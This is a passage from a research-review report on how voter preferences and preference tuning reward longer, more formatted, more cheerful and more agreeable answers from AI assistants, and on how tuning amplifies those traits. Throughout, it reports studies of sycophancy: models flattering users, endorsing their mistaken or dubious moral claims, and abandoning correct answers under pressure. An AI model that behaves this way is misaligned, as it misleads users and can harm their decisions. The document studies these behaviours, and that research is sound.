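This conclusion goes further than Liu's evidence. When models are evenly matched, their identities are bound to predict little about which answer wins. Evenly matched models can still differ in how well they answer a given prompt, and an answer that leaves out half of what the user asked for will usually be shorter and have fewer paragraphs. Style could therefore predict the winner of a close battle because it reflects the quality of the answer. Liu's figures partly support this explanation. The coefficient for word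 count fell from 0.58 to 0.14 in close match-ups, so much of the apparent importance of length elsewhere may have come from stronger models writing more.

Coefficients from these analyses can't be compared directly, because each one measures something different:

| Analysis | Measure of the length gap | Models' identities held fixed? | Result for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | Relative difference, in standard deviations | Yes | Coefficient of 0.249 |
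| Zilinskas and colleagues | Difference in tokens, in standard deviations | Yes, with 12 other traits | 8.3% better odds |
| Scale AI | Difference in tokens | Not in the raw win rates | 67% wins when 2,000 tokens longer |
| Liu | Difference in words | No | Coefficient of 0.58, or 0.14 in close match-ups |

LMSYS's coefficient of 0.249 means that a one-standard-deviation advantage in length improves an answer's odds of winning by about 28%. This effect is over three times the French one, but the ratio doesn't measure how much more Arena's voters care about length than French voters do, because a standard deviation represents a different length gap in each dataset and the French model estimates the effects of more traits. Longer answers win more often in all the analyses.

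### Why a longer answer might deserve to win

LMSYS warned that its analysis was observational. In its example, an answer that works through a problem step by step is longer and more likely to be correct. Voters may reward the correctness, but the regression will attribute some of the effect to length. Holding the model fixed doesn't solve this, because the same model may write more on topics it knows well, and its refusals are short and usually annoy the user.

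On Compar:IA, models with higher raw ratings used more bold, lists and headers, with a correlation of 0.60. The formatting may have raised their ratings, or the abilities that help a model solve a problem may also help it organise an explanation.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) comes closer to separating a model's ability from its style. It reanalyses PRISM, a dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated up to four answers to each opening prompt on a scale from 1 to 100. The study compared answers to the same prompt, controlling for which model wrote them. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, and the same increase in formatting (lists, headings and bold lines combined) with a rating 1.93 points higher. The median answer had only 57 words, so there was often room to add useful detail.

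Later in each conversation, people chose between two samples from the same model. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a longer and a shorter answer. Longer answers still tended to get higher ratings, this time by 1.84 points. Differences in ability between models can't explain this result, but the longer answer may have been more complete. People also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, but Chen and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, so they can't check whether those perceptions were correct.

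Participants' comments suggest that many people wanted the extra detail. Based on keyword rules, 24% of participants asked at least once for a longer or more detailed answer, and 7% for a shorter one. The rules miss most indirect requests, so the true shares are probably higher. Participants who asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in their later ratings. An average length coefficient therefore combines people who want more detail with people who want less.

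Sometimes the preferred answer is longer without being better. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared preferences between answers to clinical cases with separate scores for safety-critical qualities. The preferred answers were systematically longer, but preference was negatively associated with the safety scores. It is therefore hard to attribute the whole advantage of length to completeness, at least in medicine, where leaving out a warning can matter more than adding background.

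### Experiments with length and structure

The most direct test is to change an answer's appearance while keeping its content. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried this with 100 short questions from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o rewrote each answer to make it longer, with instructions to change nothing else, and then rewrote the longer version to make it shorter. They compared the two rewrites so that neither had the advantage of being an untouched original. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided the winner.

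People chose the longer version only 33.7% of the time, evidently because they don't like length that adds only padding. In one example from the paper, a ten-word sentence on the benefits of exercise becomes 41 words, and "strengthens muscles" turns into "muscular fortification through resistance training". Reward models, which are supposed to predict people's choices, preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time.

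The result for structure was very different. Reward models scored the more structured version higher 89.5% of the time, and people chose it at about the same rate. This is the best evidence that formatting itself can win votes. However, the instruction printed in the appendix for making the less structured versions was to remove agreeable language, with no mention of structure. If that isn't a printing error, the two versions may also have differed in tone. The questions were also all single sentences in English, so the result may not apply to long technical conversations.

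A second experiment varied the length of much longer documents. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, which they set by asking for more or less depth, precision and judgement. When practising lawyers compared two answers, they picked the better one about two-thirds of the time. But the better answer was also longer in 99.3% of pairs, so always choosing the longer answer would have picked the better one more often than the lawyers did.

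The researchers therefore reversed the length difference. They kept each top-quality answer and had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer by as much as it had been shorter. If the better answer had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version would have about 2,000. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged 300 of these pairs, and the better answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

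To estimate how much of the original advantage came from length, Yang and colleagues assume that being longer had helped the better answer as much as being shorter now hurt it. On that assumption, half of the fall from 70.3% to 43.7%, or 13.3 percentage points, was due to length. The original advantage over a coin toss was 20.3 points, so length accounts for about 66% of it. The estimate is imprecise because there were only 12 lawyers, and the plausible range is about 43% to 94%.

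This experiment didn't hold content fixed, because the model wrote the longer versions afresh. They may have contained more useful analysis despite the instructions to be less thorough. That probably explains why the two experiments seem to disagree, since a model can raise more issues in a legal memo twice as long, whereas stretching a sentence adds no information. Padding is also harder to notice in a long memo than in a sentence. The results don't show whether the lawyers were rewarding extra substance or relying on length because checking every point would have taken too long.

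*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) found, in experiments with multiple-choice and short-answer questions, that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. This finding is about confidence rather than votes, but people presumably tend to vote for whichever of two answers they are more confident in.

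### Bias or quality?

Even a perfect experiment on formatting wouldn't settle whether voters are biased. Suppose an answer with headings won 60% of the time against the same answer without them. The headings would have caused some of those wins, but people might have chosen that version because they could find what they needed more quickly, which is a real improvement for a reader.

Research on learning gives some support to this view. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis of 103 studies, with 12,201 participants, on cues such as headings and highlighted text in teaching materials. On average, people given these cues remembered the material better, were better at applying it to new problems, and reported less mental effort. Learning from a textbook differs from choosing between two chatbots, but the finding suggests that formatting can help readers as well as decorate the text.

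Whether a style trait counts as bias depends on whether it helps the reader. A bold heading improves an answer when it marks the main point, but probably not when the reply is only two sentences long. Extra length is useful if it supplies a missing step, though it can also mislead by making a wrong answer more convincing. A style coefficient averages over all these cases, so style control removes the useful effects of style along with the others.

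Votes can favour a style whether voters are discerning or easily impressed, but which they are affects what kind of answer would spread. Padded answers lost in the one experiment that isolated padding, so a developer would gain little from having a model say the same thing in more words. Adding points, examples and headings looks like a better way to win votes, even when users only wanted a quick reply.

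## Whether votes reward flattery and warmth

A program can count words and bullet points, but someone has to judge whether an answer is flattering. Researchers usually study flattery as part of sycophancy, the wider habit of telling users what they want to hear. Sycophancy takes several forms, and people don't respond to all of them the same way.

### Four ways to please a user

Suppose someone writes that they leave cooked rice on the counter overnight because reheating kills anything harmful, and adds that fried rice is nicer than fresh rice. They are wrong about reheating, because bacteria in rice can leave a toxin that survives cooking. An assistant could correct the mistake in a cheerful tone. It could praise the user as a resourceful cook. It could agree that fried rice is nicer, which is a matter of taste, or agree that reheating makes the rice safe, which might make the user ill.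 An answer can do any one of these things without the others, so each needs to be measured separately.

| Behaviour | Common measure | How the measure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful tone | An AI model sorts answers from very negative to very positive | A polite correction may count as negative, and praise of the user as positive |
| Praise of the user | People rate how flattering a conversation is, or researchers check whether feedback gets kinder when users say the work is theirs | People may call praise excessive only when they already dislike the assistant |
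| Agreement with an opinion | A user states a view, and the assistant chooses between two positions | The assistant might have chosen the same position anyway |
| Agreement with an error | A user disputes a correct answer, and researchers count how often the assistant gives it up | The assistant may have been unsure of the answer, and many questions have no agreed answer |

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, show how far these measures can diverge. They tested four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions: objective, default, mildly sycophantic and strongly sycophantic. The two sycophantic versions each affirmed users in 94% of responses. But when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the objective version still ended with the right one 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic version 44.7% and the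 strongly sycophantic version only 8.7%. The order was different for feedback. When users said they liked a piece of work, the default gave kinder feedback in 94.7% of the comparisons that weren't ties, slightly more often than the strongly sycophantic version did.

### Cheerful answers on Arena

In April 2025, Arena's researchers added tone to style control and called the result sentiment control. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash read each conversation and put the assistant's tone into one of five classes:

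- very positive: extremely enthusiastic, cheerful or encouraging;
- positive: friendly and supportive;
- neutral: calm and factual;
- negative: slightly dismissive or mildly critical;
- very negative: angry, sarcastic or strongly dismissive.

The instructions told Gemini to ignore the user's messages and any cheerfulness or gloom in the subject itself. The researchers added the five classes and an emoji count to the regression. They also ran it without length and formatting.

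| Trait | Coefficient with all traits | Coefficient with tone and emojis only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | |
| Headers | 0.0290 | |
| Lists | 0.0201 | |
| Bold | 0.0135 | |
| Emojis | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

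Voters slightly favoured cheerful answers. With all the traits included, the coefficients for very positive and neutral tone differ by 0.054. If one unit means that an answer has that tone, the difference is worth about 9 leaderboard points, and a very positive answer should beat a neutral one from an equally strong model about 51% of the time. The post doesn't say whether the analysis rescaled the tone variables as it did length. Even if rescaling made the effect three times as large, the win rate would be only 54%.

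The raw advantage is much larger, with very positive answers beating neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Most of the advantage over neutral answers must therefore come from other differences, such as the length of the answers or the strength of the models that wrote them. The second column of the table is consistent with this, since the gap between very positive and neutral answers grows to 0.088 when length and formatting are left out.

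Very negative answers did surprisingly well, beating neutral ones 54% of the time and negative ones 65%. Chen and colleagues think this comes from users who ask the assistant to insult them for fun and don't want it to hold back. Emojis made almost no difference, although the French voters slightly favoured them.

After controlling for tone, emojis, length and formatting, xAI's Grok 3 ranked lower, as did the experimental Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had customized for people's preferences. Anthropic's Claude 3.7, which wrote more neutrally, ranked higher. It is unclear how much of this is due to tone, because controlling for length and formatting alone also changes the rankings.

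Chen and colleagues caution that cheerful answers may also be better ones. The classes are also broad. "Highly encouraging" covers answers that praise the user as well as those that are merely upbeat, and "mildly critical" could describe an answer that corrects a mistake. The coefficients show that voters lean towards a pleasant manner, but not whether they are responding to warmth, praise or agreement.

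### Praise and enthusiasm have opposite effects

A questionnaire from psychologists at the University of Toronto separates flattery from warmth. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had people read conversations between a chatbot and someone else, then rate the chatbot on a list of statements. The ratings fell into three groups: uncritical agreement (supporting the person's view without questioning it), obsequiousness (flattery and eagerness to please), and excitement (enthusiasm about the conversation).

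The table shows how each group correlated with other ratings of the chatbot in two samples of almost 300 people each.

| | Trust | Intention to use | Quality of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | −0.01, 0.02 | 0.01, 0.07 | −0.08, 0.00 |
| Obsequiousness | −0.26, −0.34 | −0.18, −0.23 | −0.27, −0.33 |
| Excitement | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.29, 0.32 | 0.26, 0.26 |

People thought better of a chatbot when it was enthusiastic and worse of it when it flattered them. Whether it agreed with them made no clear difference. If Arena voters react similarly, a regression on tone would detect their liking for enthusiasm but not their dislike of flattery.

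These correlations have two weaknesses. One of the statements was that the chatbot "showed excessive flattery", and calling flattery excessive already expresses disapproval. The readers were also reading flattery aimed at someone else. A compliment that sounds false to an onlooker may still please the person who receives it, and that person is the one who votes on Arena.

A 2026 experiment by Sun and Wang supports the distinction. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) summarises the result: agreement increased people's trust in an assistant that did not flatter them.

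### Agreement in the recorded votes

The idea that human preferences encourage sycophancy owes much to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023). They took 15,000 pairs of answers from public preference data that Anthropic had collected from paid raters. They had GPT-4 compare the answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, and used a regression to estimate how each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of those choices. But no feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

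In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 common misconceptions. Raters chose between an answer that corrected the user with an explanation and one that agreed persuasively. They usually preferred the correction, though less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. These raters didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, and an Arena user who believes the one they have just typed may take correction less well.

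*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, analyzes votes from 12,759 Arena battles in which the user had made a claim. An AI grader scored each answer on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging the claim to explicitly endorsing it. The two answers got the same score in 51.8% of battles. The more agreeable answer won in 28.4% and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, so when the scores differed, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time.

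Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic, so the grader also judged whether each claim was valid. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people's preference for agreement is weak and concentrated in cases where agreement is often appropriate, but this describes the Arena votes only partly. Winning responses were more agreeable by 14.2 points when users made valid factual claims and by 23.4 points when users made invalid moral claims, the largest gap listed for Arena. In Community Alignment, a dataset of judgements from people in five countries, the gap for invalid moral claims was −2.3 points.

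The 23.4-point figure may rest on a small sample, because the breakdown includes any category with more than 100 comparisons. The gaps are also raw differences between winners and losers. Unlike style coefficients, they don't control for which model wrote the answer or how long it was, and an answer that challenges the user may have lost because it was also a short refusal. Still, this is the most direct evidence that some of Arena's votes reward agreement when the user needed to hear an objection.

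### Agreement in experiments

The best-known experiment that deliberately varies agreement is in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The paper first measures how often 11 AI models affirmed what users had done or planned to do. Across the models, the rate was 49% higher than for people. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the forum had decided they were. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

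These rates count only answers that clearly approved or disapproved. For general advice questions, that left a median of 885 usable answers per model out of 3,027 questions, so the rates don't describe a typical reply. They also don't show that votes made the models agreeable. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the sycophancy in three open models was present before preference tuning began.

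The second part of the *Science* study tested how people react to approval and criticism in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either approved of their conduct or criticised it. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Participants rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the approving assistant 6% to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. After the live chats, those who had received approval were more convinced they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

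One experiment also varied the tone, giving some people a warm, human-like reply and others a machine-like one. Tone alone had no clear effect on ratings of quality or willingness to return. People cared whether the reply took their side, and a friendly style did little to change that.

The critical chatbot in this comparison was harsh, though. For the live chat, it was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to a preprint of the study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). People may have been rejecting condemnation more than seeking approval. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often read neutral replies as approval.

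*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of GPT-4o that had the same instructions on tone and formatting. One affirmed the user's views, a neutral one set out several perspectives without taking sides, and one questioned what the user said. In one experiment, 500 people briefly discussed a personal problem with all three, unlabelled and in random order, and then picked the one they would most like to continue with. The affirming version was chosen 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

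This experiment is the most similar of these experiments to a vote on Arena, because people compared unnamed assistants on a problem of their own. But it covered only personal advice, and someone who wants a spreadsheet formula fixed has less reason to care about feeling understood.

### How much agreement is enough?

Making an ordinary assistant more sycophantic doesn't seem to make people like it more. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. On five-point scales, people rated the objective version 0.78 points lower than the default for respect and 0.64 lower for satisfaction. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the default. With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small difference. The instructions for the versions also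 changed tone and agreement together, so the objective version may have lost points for being cold.

In a larger experiment, people found a more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than a standard one. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people a series of decisions, such as how to invest some money or how much to give a stranger, and asked which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the choice with the standard chatbot, which made 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Others used a version instructed to be more sycophantic, which agreed with and flattered them more. There was weaker evidence (p < 0.10) that people were also less willing to use the more sycophantic version again, a choice that could determine which chatbot they got for a later decision. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing assistants may already be close to users' "bliss point", the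 amount of validation they like best.

The experiments are consistent with each other if people dislike an assistant that keeps challenging them but get little from one that agrees more than usual. An assistant much blunter than its rivals would then lose votes, while a much more sycophantic one would gain few or none. Selection by votes could therefore keep assistants agreeable without making each generation more agreeable than the last. Biologists call this stabilising selection, because it favours a middle value over both extremes.

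### A hint that voters accept condescension

One small analysis suggests that voters may even favour assistants that talk down to them. *Opus 5.5 is the most condescending model*, published by the blogger micjm on November 30, 2026, used about 3,000 battles from Agent Duel, a site where people vote between AI coding agents. An AI judge read the agents' final messages without their names and picked the more condescending one in each battle. Across 12 models, scores based on these picks had a correlation of 0.57 with places on the site's leaderboard (p = 0.052). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was the most condescending and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol the least. The judge's scores for how confident the messages sounded showed no such relationship, so a preference for confident answers probably doesn't explain the result.

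micjm thinks the correlation "looks real", but 12 models are too few to tell. A standard 95% interval for a correlation of 0.57 among 12 points runs from about −0.01 to 0.86, which includes no relationship at all as well as a very strong one. The 12 models aren't fully independent either, because some come from the same company and may share a manner. When the judge could answer that neither message was condescending, it did so 95% of the time, so any difference is slight.

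Smarter models may be more condescending, as micjm notes, so even a firm correlation wouldn't show that voters enjoy condescension. People who vote on coding agents care whether the code works, and may put up with a condescending tone from an agent that fixed the bug.

### One vote or weeks of use

Flattery may work better in a single Arena battle than in daily use. An Arena voter uses each assistant only briefly and can take a compliment as a response to what they wrote. Someone whose assistant calls every question smart soon learns that the compliment means nothing. The harm from bad agreement also tends to appear late. If an assistant approves of a poor plan, the user may discover the problem only after carrying it out, long after any vote.

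Battles have an advantage over daily use when one assistant accepts the user's mistake and the other corrects it, because the voter sees the disagreement and has a reason to check. Someone who uses a single assistant for weeks may never see the correction.

Users complain about flattery, as they did about the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines online discussions of ChatGPT, including one from a user who found its flattery annoying and no longer trusted its evaluations. About 1.29% of the discussions raised a problem with trust. But people who post about an assistant's manner aren't typical users, and their complaints don't show how many others enjoyed the flattery.

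The best evidence on longer use is a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. They randomly assigned 1,364 people to the affirming, neutral or questioning assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations and rated each one. The conversations were about personal matters, and many involved a doubtful decision such as ending a friendship. People who got the affirming version consistently found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards. Their sense of being understood grew over the three weeks, faster than with the neutral version. Other ratings stayed level or fell slightly.

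People didn't tire of agreement in this trial, but they may still tire of compliments, which the researchers didn't vary separately. Participants also couldn't switch assistants, and each conversation started with no memory of earlier ones, so the trial can't show which assistant people would have kept using. People with the affirming assistant were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, scoring 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one. The difference is small, but a vote cast at the end of a chat couldn't have revealed it.

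## How preference tuning carries rewarded traits into the next model

Voters tend to prefer longer, better-formatted and more cheerful answers, but most of these preferences are slight. Preference tuning can make an assistant show a trait in most of its answers even when voters only slightly prefer it.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) was an early demonstration of preference tuning. It applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to GPT-3. People preferred answers from a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This gave developers good reason to adopt the method, regardless of how it affected style.

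### How a slight preference grows

Tuning tries to raise the reward without moving the model too far from where it started. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives the standard objective, which training tries to make as large as possible:

average reward − β × KL(new model, starting model)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old model's. It is zero if nothing has changed, and β sets how strongly training penalizes divergence. Without this penalty, training could push the model to produce strange text that happens to score well.

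The objective has an exact solution:

new probability of an answer = starting probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is a number that makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1.

Suppose the lengths of an assistant's answers are normally distributed, with a mean of 400 tokens and a standard deviation of 100. The reward model gives 0.001 per token, and β is 0.1. An extra 100 tokens then adds 0.1 to the reward and multiplies an answer's probability by exp(0.1/0.1), or about 2.7. Multiplying a normal curve by exp(a × length) leaves its spread unchanged and moves its mean by a times the variance. Here a is 0.001/0.1, or 0.01, and the variance is 100², so the mean rises by 100 tokens, to 500.

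The rise stops there because the penalty grows with the square of the distance. A rise of 100 tokens adds 0.1 to the reward and 0.05 to the penalty. A rise of 200 tokens adds 0.2 to each, which leaves no net gain.

A slight preference produces this change. An answer 100 tokens longer earns 0.1 more reward, which in the Bradley-Terry model means it wins 52.5% of the time. Yet half of the tuned model's answers exceed 500 tokens, compared with 16% before tuning. Halving β would double the increase in length, and a second round of tuning starting from the new model would add another 100 tokens.

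The same formula works for habits that an answer either has or lacks. Suppose 10% of a model's answers open with a compliment, and an answer with the compliment wins 55% of votes against the same answer without it, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2. With β at 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of a compliment by exp(2), or about 7.4, so the share of answers that open with one rises to 45%. If answers with the compliment won only 45% of votes, that share would fall to about 1.5%. A habit that the starting model never shows would stay at zero however people voted.

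Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the general rule, although their β is the inverse of the one used here:

change in the average trait = Cov(exp(reward / β), trait) / average of exp(reward / β)

This formula is the selection term of Price's equation, with answers in place of models and exp(reward/β) as their fitness. A trait becomes more common if high-scoring answers tend to have it, whether or not it caused the high scores. Real training only approximates the formula, because developers have limited preference data and stop before reaching the exact solution.

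### Length in an early experiment

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tuned small versions of Llama, Meta's openly released language model, on three sets of preferences. The first came from people comparing answers to general questions, the second from upvotes on Stack Exchange, and the third from an AI model that wrote deliberately better and worse replies.

| Preference data | How often the longer answer was preferred | Mean tokens before tuning | Mean tokens after | Share of reward gain not due to length |
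|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (people) | 55.7% | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Stack Exchange (upvotes) | 59.6% | 203 | 257 | 53% |
| RLCD (AI-made) | 63.1% | 59 | 94 | 27% |

Singhal and colleagues calculated the last column by comparing answers of similar length before and after tuning. On WebGPT, nearly all the improvement in reward came from longer answers. Stack Exchange answers were already close to the maximum length the experiment allowed, so tuning could not lengthen them as much.

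Answers grew most on WebGPT, where people's preference for length was weakest. The size of that preference therefore can't explain the difference, but the reward model probably can. It predicted people's choices only 61.5% of the time, yet its scores for answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.72 with their length. Reward models seemed to learn mainly from a small number of easy examples, in which the better answer was usually the longer one, and to make little progress on the rest.

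The researchers then replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded length alone, up to a target. AI judges preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to the untuned model's 56% of the time, almost as often as they preferred answers from ordinary tuning (58%). The other two datasets gave similar results. Any preference the judges have for length can't fully explain this. Picking the longest of eight untuned answers produced longer answers on average (141 tokens, against 118 with the rule), but they won only 48% of comparisons. Rewarding length apparently also changed something else, perhaps making the answers more descriptive.

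Balancing the data, so that long and short answers won equally often, had mixed effects. On Stack Exchange, the tuned answers averaged only 148 tokens, and the AI judges preferred them to those from ordinary tuning 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model predicted people's choices barely better than chance. On RLCD, the balanced reward model's scores still correlated with length (0.62).

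Later work suggests that the problem has persisted, though some of the preference for longer answers is justified. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that ready-made reward models favoured verbose and confident language. When an answer matched a user's values but not their preferred style, the models still tended to favour style. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2025) separated the qualities that AI judges reward into those that depend on length and those that don't, and found that length affects the judgements through the amount of information in an answer.

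### A few hundred pairs can teach a taste for lists

It takes even less to teach a reward model to favor formatting. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, started with about 71,600 preference pairs and removed those that contained the formatting they wanted to study. They then added a few pairs in which the formatted answer won, trained a reward model, and tested it on answers that differed only in formatting.

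With no added pairs, the reward model scored the version with a list higher 51% of the time. Adding about 100 list pairs (0.14% of the data) raised this to 71.5%, and adding about 500 (0.7%) raised it to 77.5%. Adding about 500 pairs with bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. The added pairs were more one-sided than real votes, since voters often disagree about formatting. The test therefore shows how sensitive a reward model can be, but not how biased a typical one is.

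Zhang and colleagues then tuned assistants with these reward models. In one test with Llama 3, bold text and lists became more common even when the reward model had never seen the added pairs. The increase was greater when the assistant kept writing new answers for the reward model to score during training. One round of this training on 20,000 prompts produced about as much formatting as training once on 60,000 prompts with answers from the starting model, and later rounds added more. This fits the formula, since each round starts from a model that already uses more formatting than the one before it.

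### Where reward models diverge from people

A reward model can also give higher scores to traits that people don't prefer. Bharadwaj and colleagues, whose rewriting experiment found that people dislike padding, tested five traits: length, structure, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. For each trait, they took 100 pairs of answers and compared the scores from four reward models with the majority choice of three people. All four models were trained on the widely used Skywork collection.

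On average, the reward models disagreed with people on 39.4% of pairs. They disagreed more than 50% of the time for vagueness and jargon. The reward models chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. In one example, people preferred a specific account of research on clarifying questions, while the reward model scored higher a broad list that named many aspects of the subject without explaining any. The reward models agreed with people most often about structure.

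People chose the answer that agreed more with the user about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often. Yet the reward models and people disagreed on about 41% of individual pairs, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. A reward model can therefore favor agreement about as often as people do, but in different cases. AI judges such as GPT-4o, prompted to choose between answers, picked the more agreeable one about 75% to 85% of the time.

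People's choices were also an unreliable standard for some traits. The agreement figures imply that all three judges chose the same answer in only about 16% of the length pairs, excluding ties and three-way splits. Judges agreed far more often on vagueness, but those judges were the researchers.

On the rewritten pairs, the five traits had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. Some of the reward models' preferences came from their training data. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, annotators chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it. The annotators showed no comparable preference for length or vagueness, so a simple skew in the training labels doesn't explain why the models favoured both.

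The remedy was to show the reward models examples in which the unwanted trait loses. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had the trait, had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer, and kept the winner unchanged. If padding was the problem, for instance, the reward model now saw a padded answer lose to a plain one. Between 500 and 1,000 such examples per trait, with some ordinary ones added for structure and jargon, produced these changes:

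| Trait | Change in how often reward models favoured it (percentage points, with 95% interval) | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points, with 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
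| Agreement | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Average disagreement between the reward models and people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The improvement is clear only for vagueness and jargon. The reward models had already matched people's taste for structure, so training them to avoid structure probably made them slightly worse. Training against length, jargon and vagueness together reduced the preference for longer answers from 60.1% to 45.2%, still well above people's 33.7%. The experiment tested only reward models, so it doesn't show how much an assistant's style would change.

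### Agreement grows on some questions and shrinks on others

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models give higher scores to replies that agree with a user's mistake. For each factual question, in which the user suggests or defends a wrong answer, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

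The researchers then sampled several answers from an assistant and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As they sampled more answers, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on questions where the reward model had favoured agreement, and less often on the others. The same method can therefore make an assistant more or less sycophantic, depending on what people ask it. In a separate check, a preference-tuned assistant agreed with users' mistakes more often than the version without that tuning.

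Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, because someone who holds a mistaken belief may vote for the answer that shares it. Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts, whereas hired raters usually judge answers to other people's. If the conjecture is right, training on Arena's votes would make a model agree with users' errors more than training on hired raters' choices would.

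### Why do assistants overuse certain words?

After ChatGPT appeared, words such as "delve" and "intricate" became much more common in scientific abstracts. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 such words and looked for a cause. They found that the words weren't especially common in likely training texts or in any regional variety of English they checked. A comparison of two Llama models suggested that later training was the cause, but an experiment with human readers was inconclusive, partly because people had become wary of "delve".

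*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), a follow-up study, compared how two versions of Llama 3.2 continued thousands of medical abstracts. One was the base model, which had learned only to predict text, and the other had gone through instruction training and preference tuning. The tuned version used "underscore" 124.9 times per million words, compared with 4.3 for the base model, and "nuanced" 51.4 times, compared with 0.6. The increase of over 8,000% for "nuanced" is based on only one or two uses by the base model.

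Juzek and Ward then recruited 400 people from countries like those where AI companies often hire raters. Each person compared pairs of equally long abstracts, where one abstract in each pair used more words typical of the tuned model. After excluding careless participants, Juzek and Ward had 4,039 ratings, and participants chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

With β at 0.1, the formula implies that so small a preference would make the preferred kind of abstract about 2.6 times as common relative to the other, far short of the 29-fold increase in "underscore". A β of about 0.03 would be enough, as might several rounds of tuning, but people were judging whole abstracts, not single words. "Nuanced" is even harder to explain this way, because it increased more than any other word, yet abstracts containing it won only 46.6% of the time. People may have learned to recognise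 it as a sign of AI writing, as they had with "delve".

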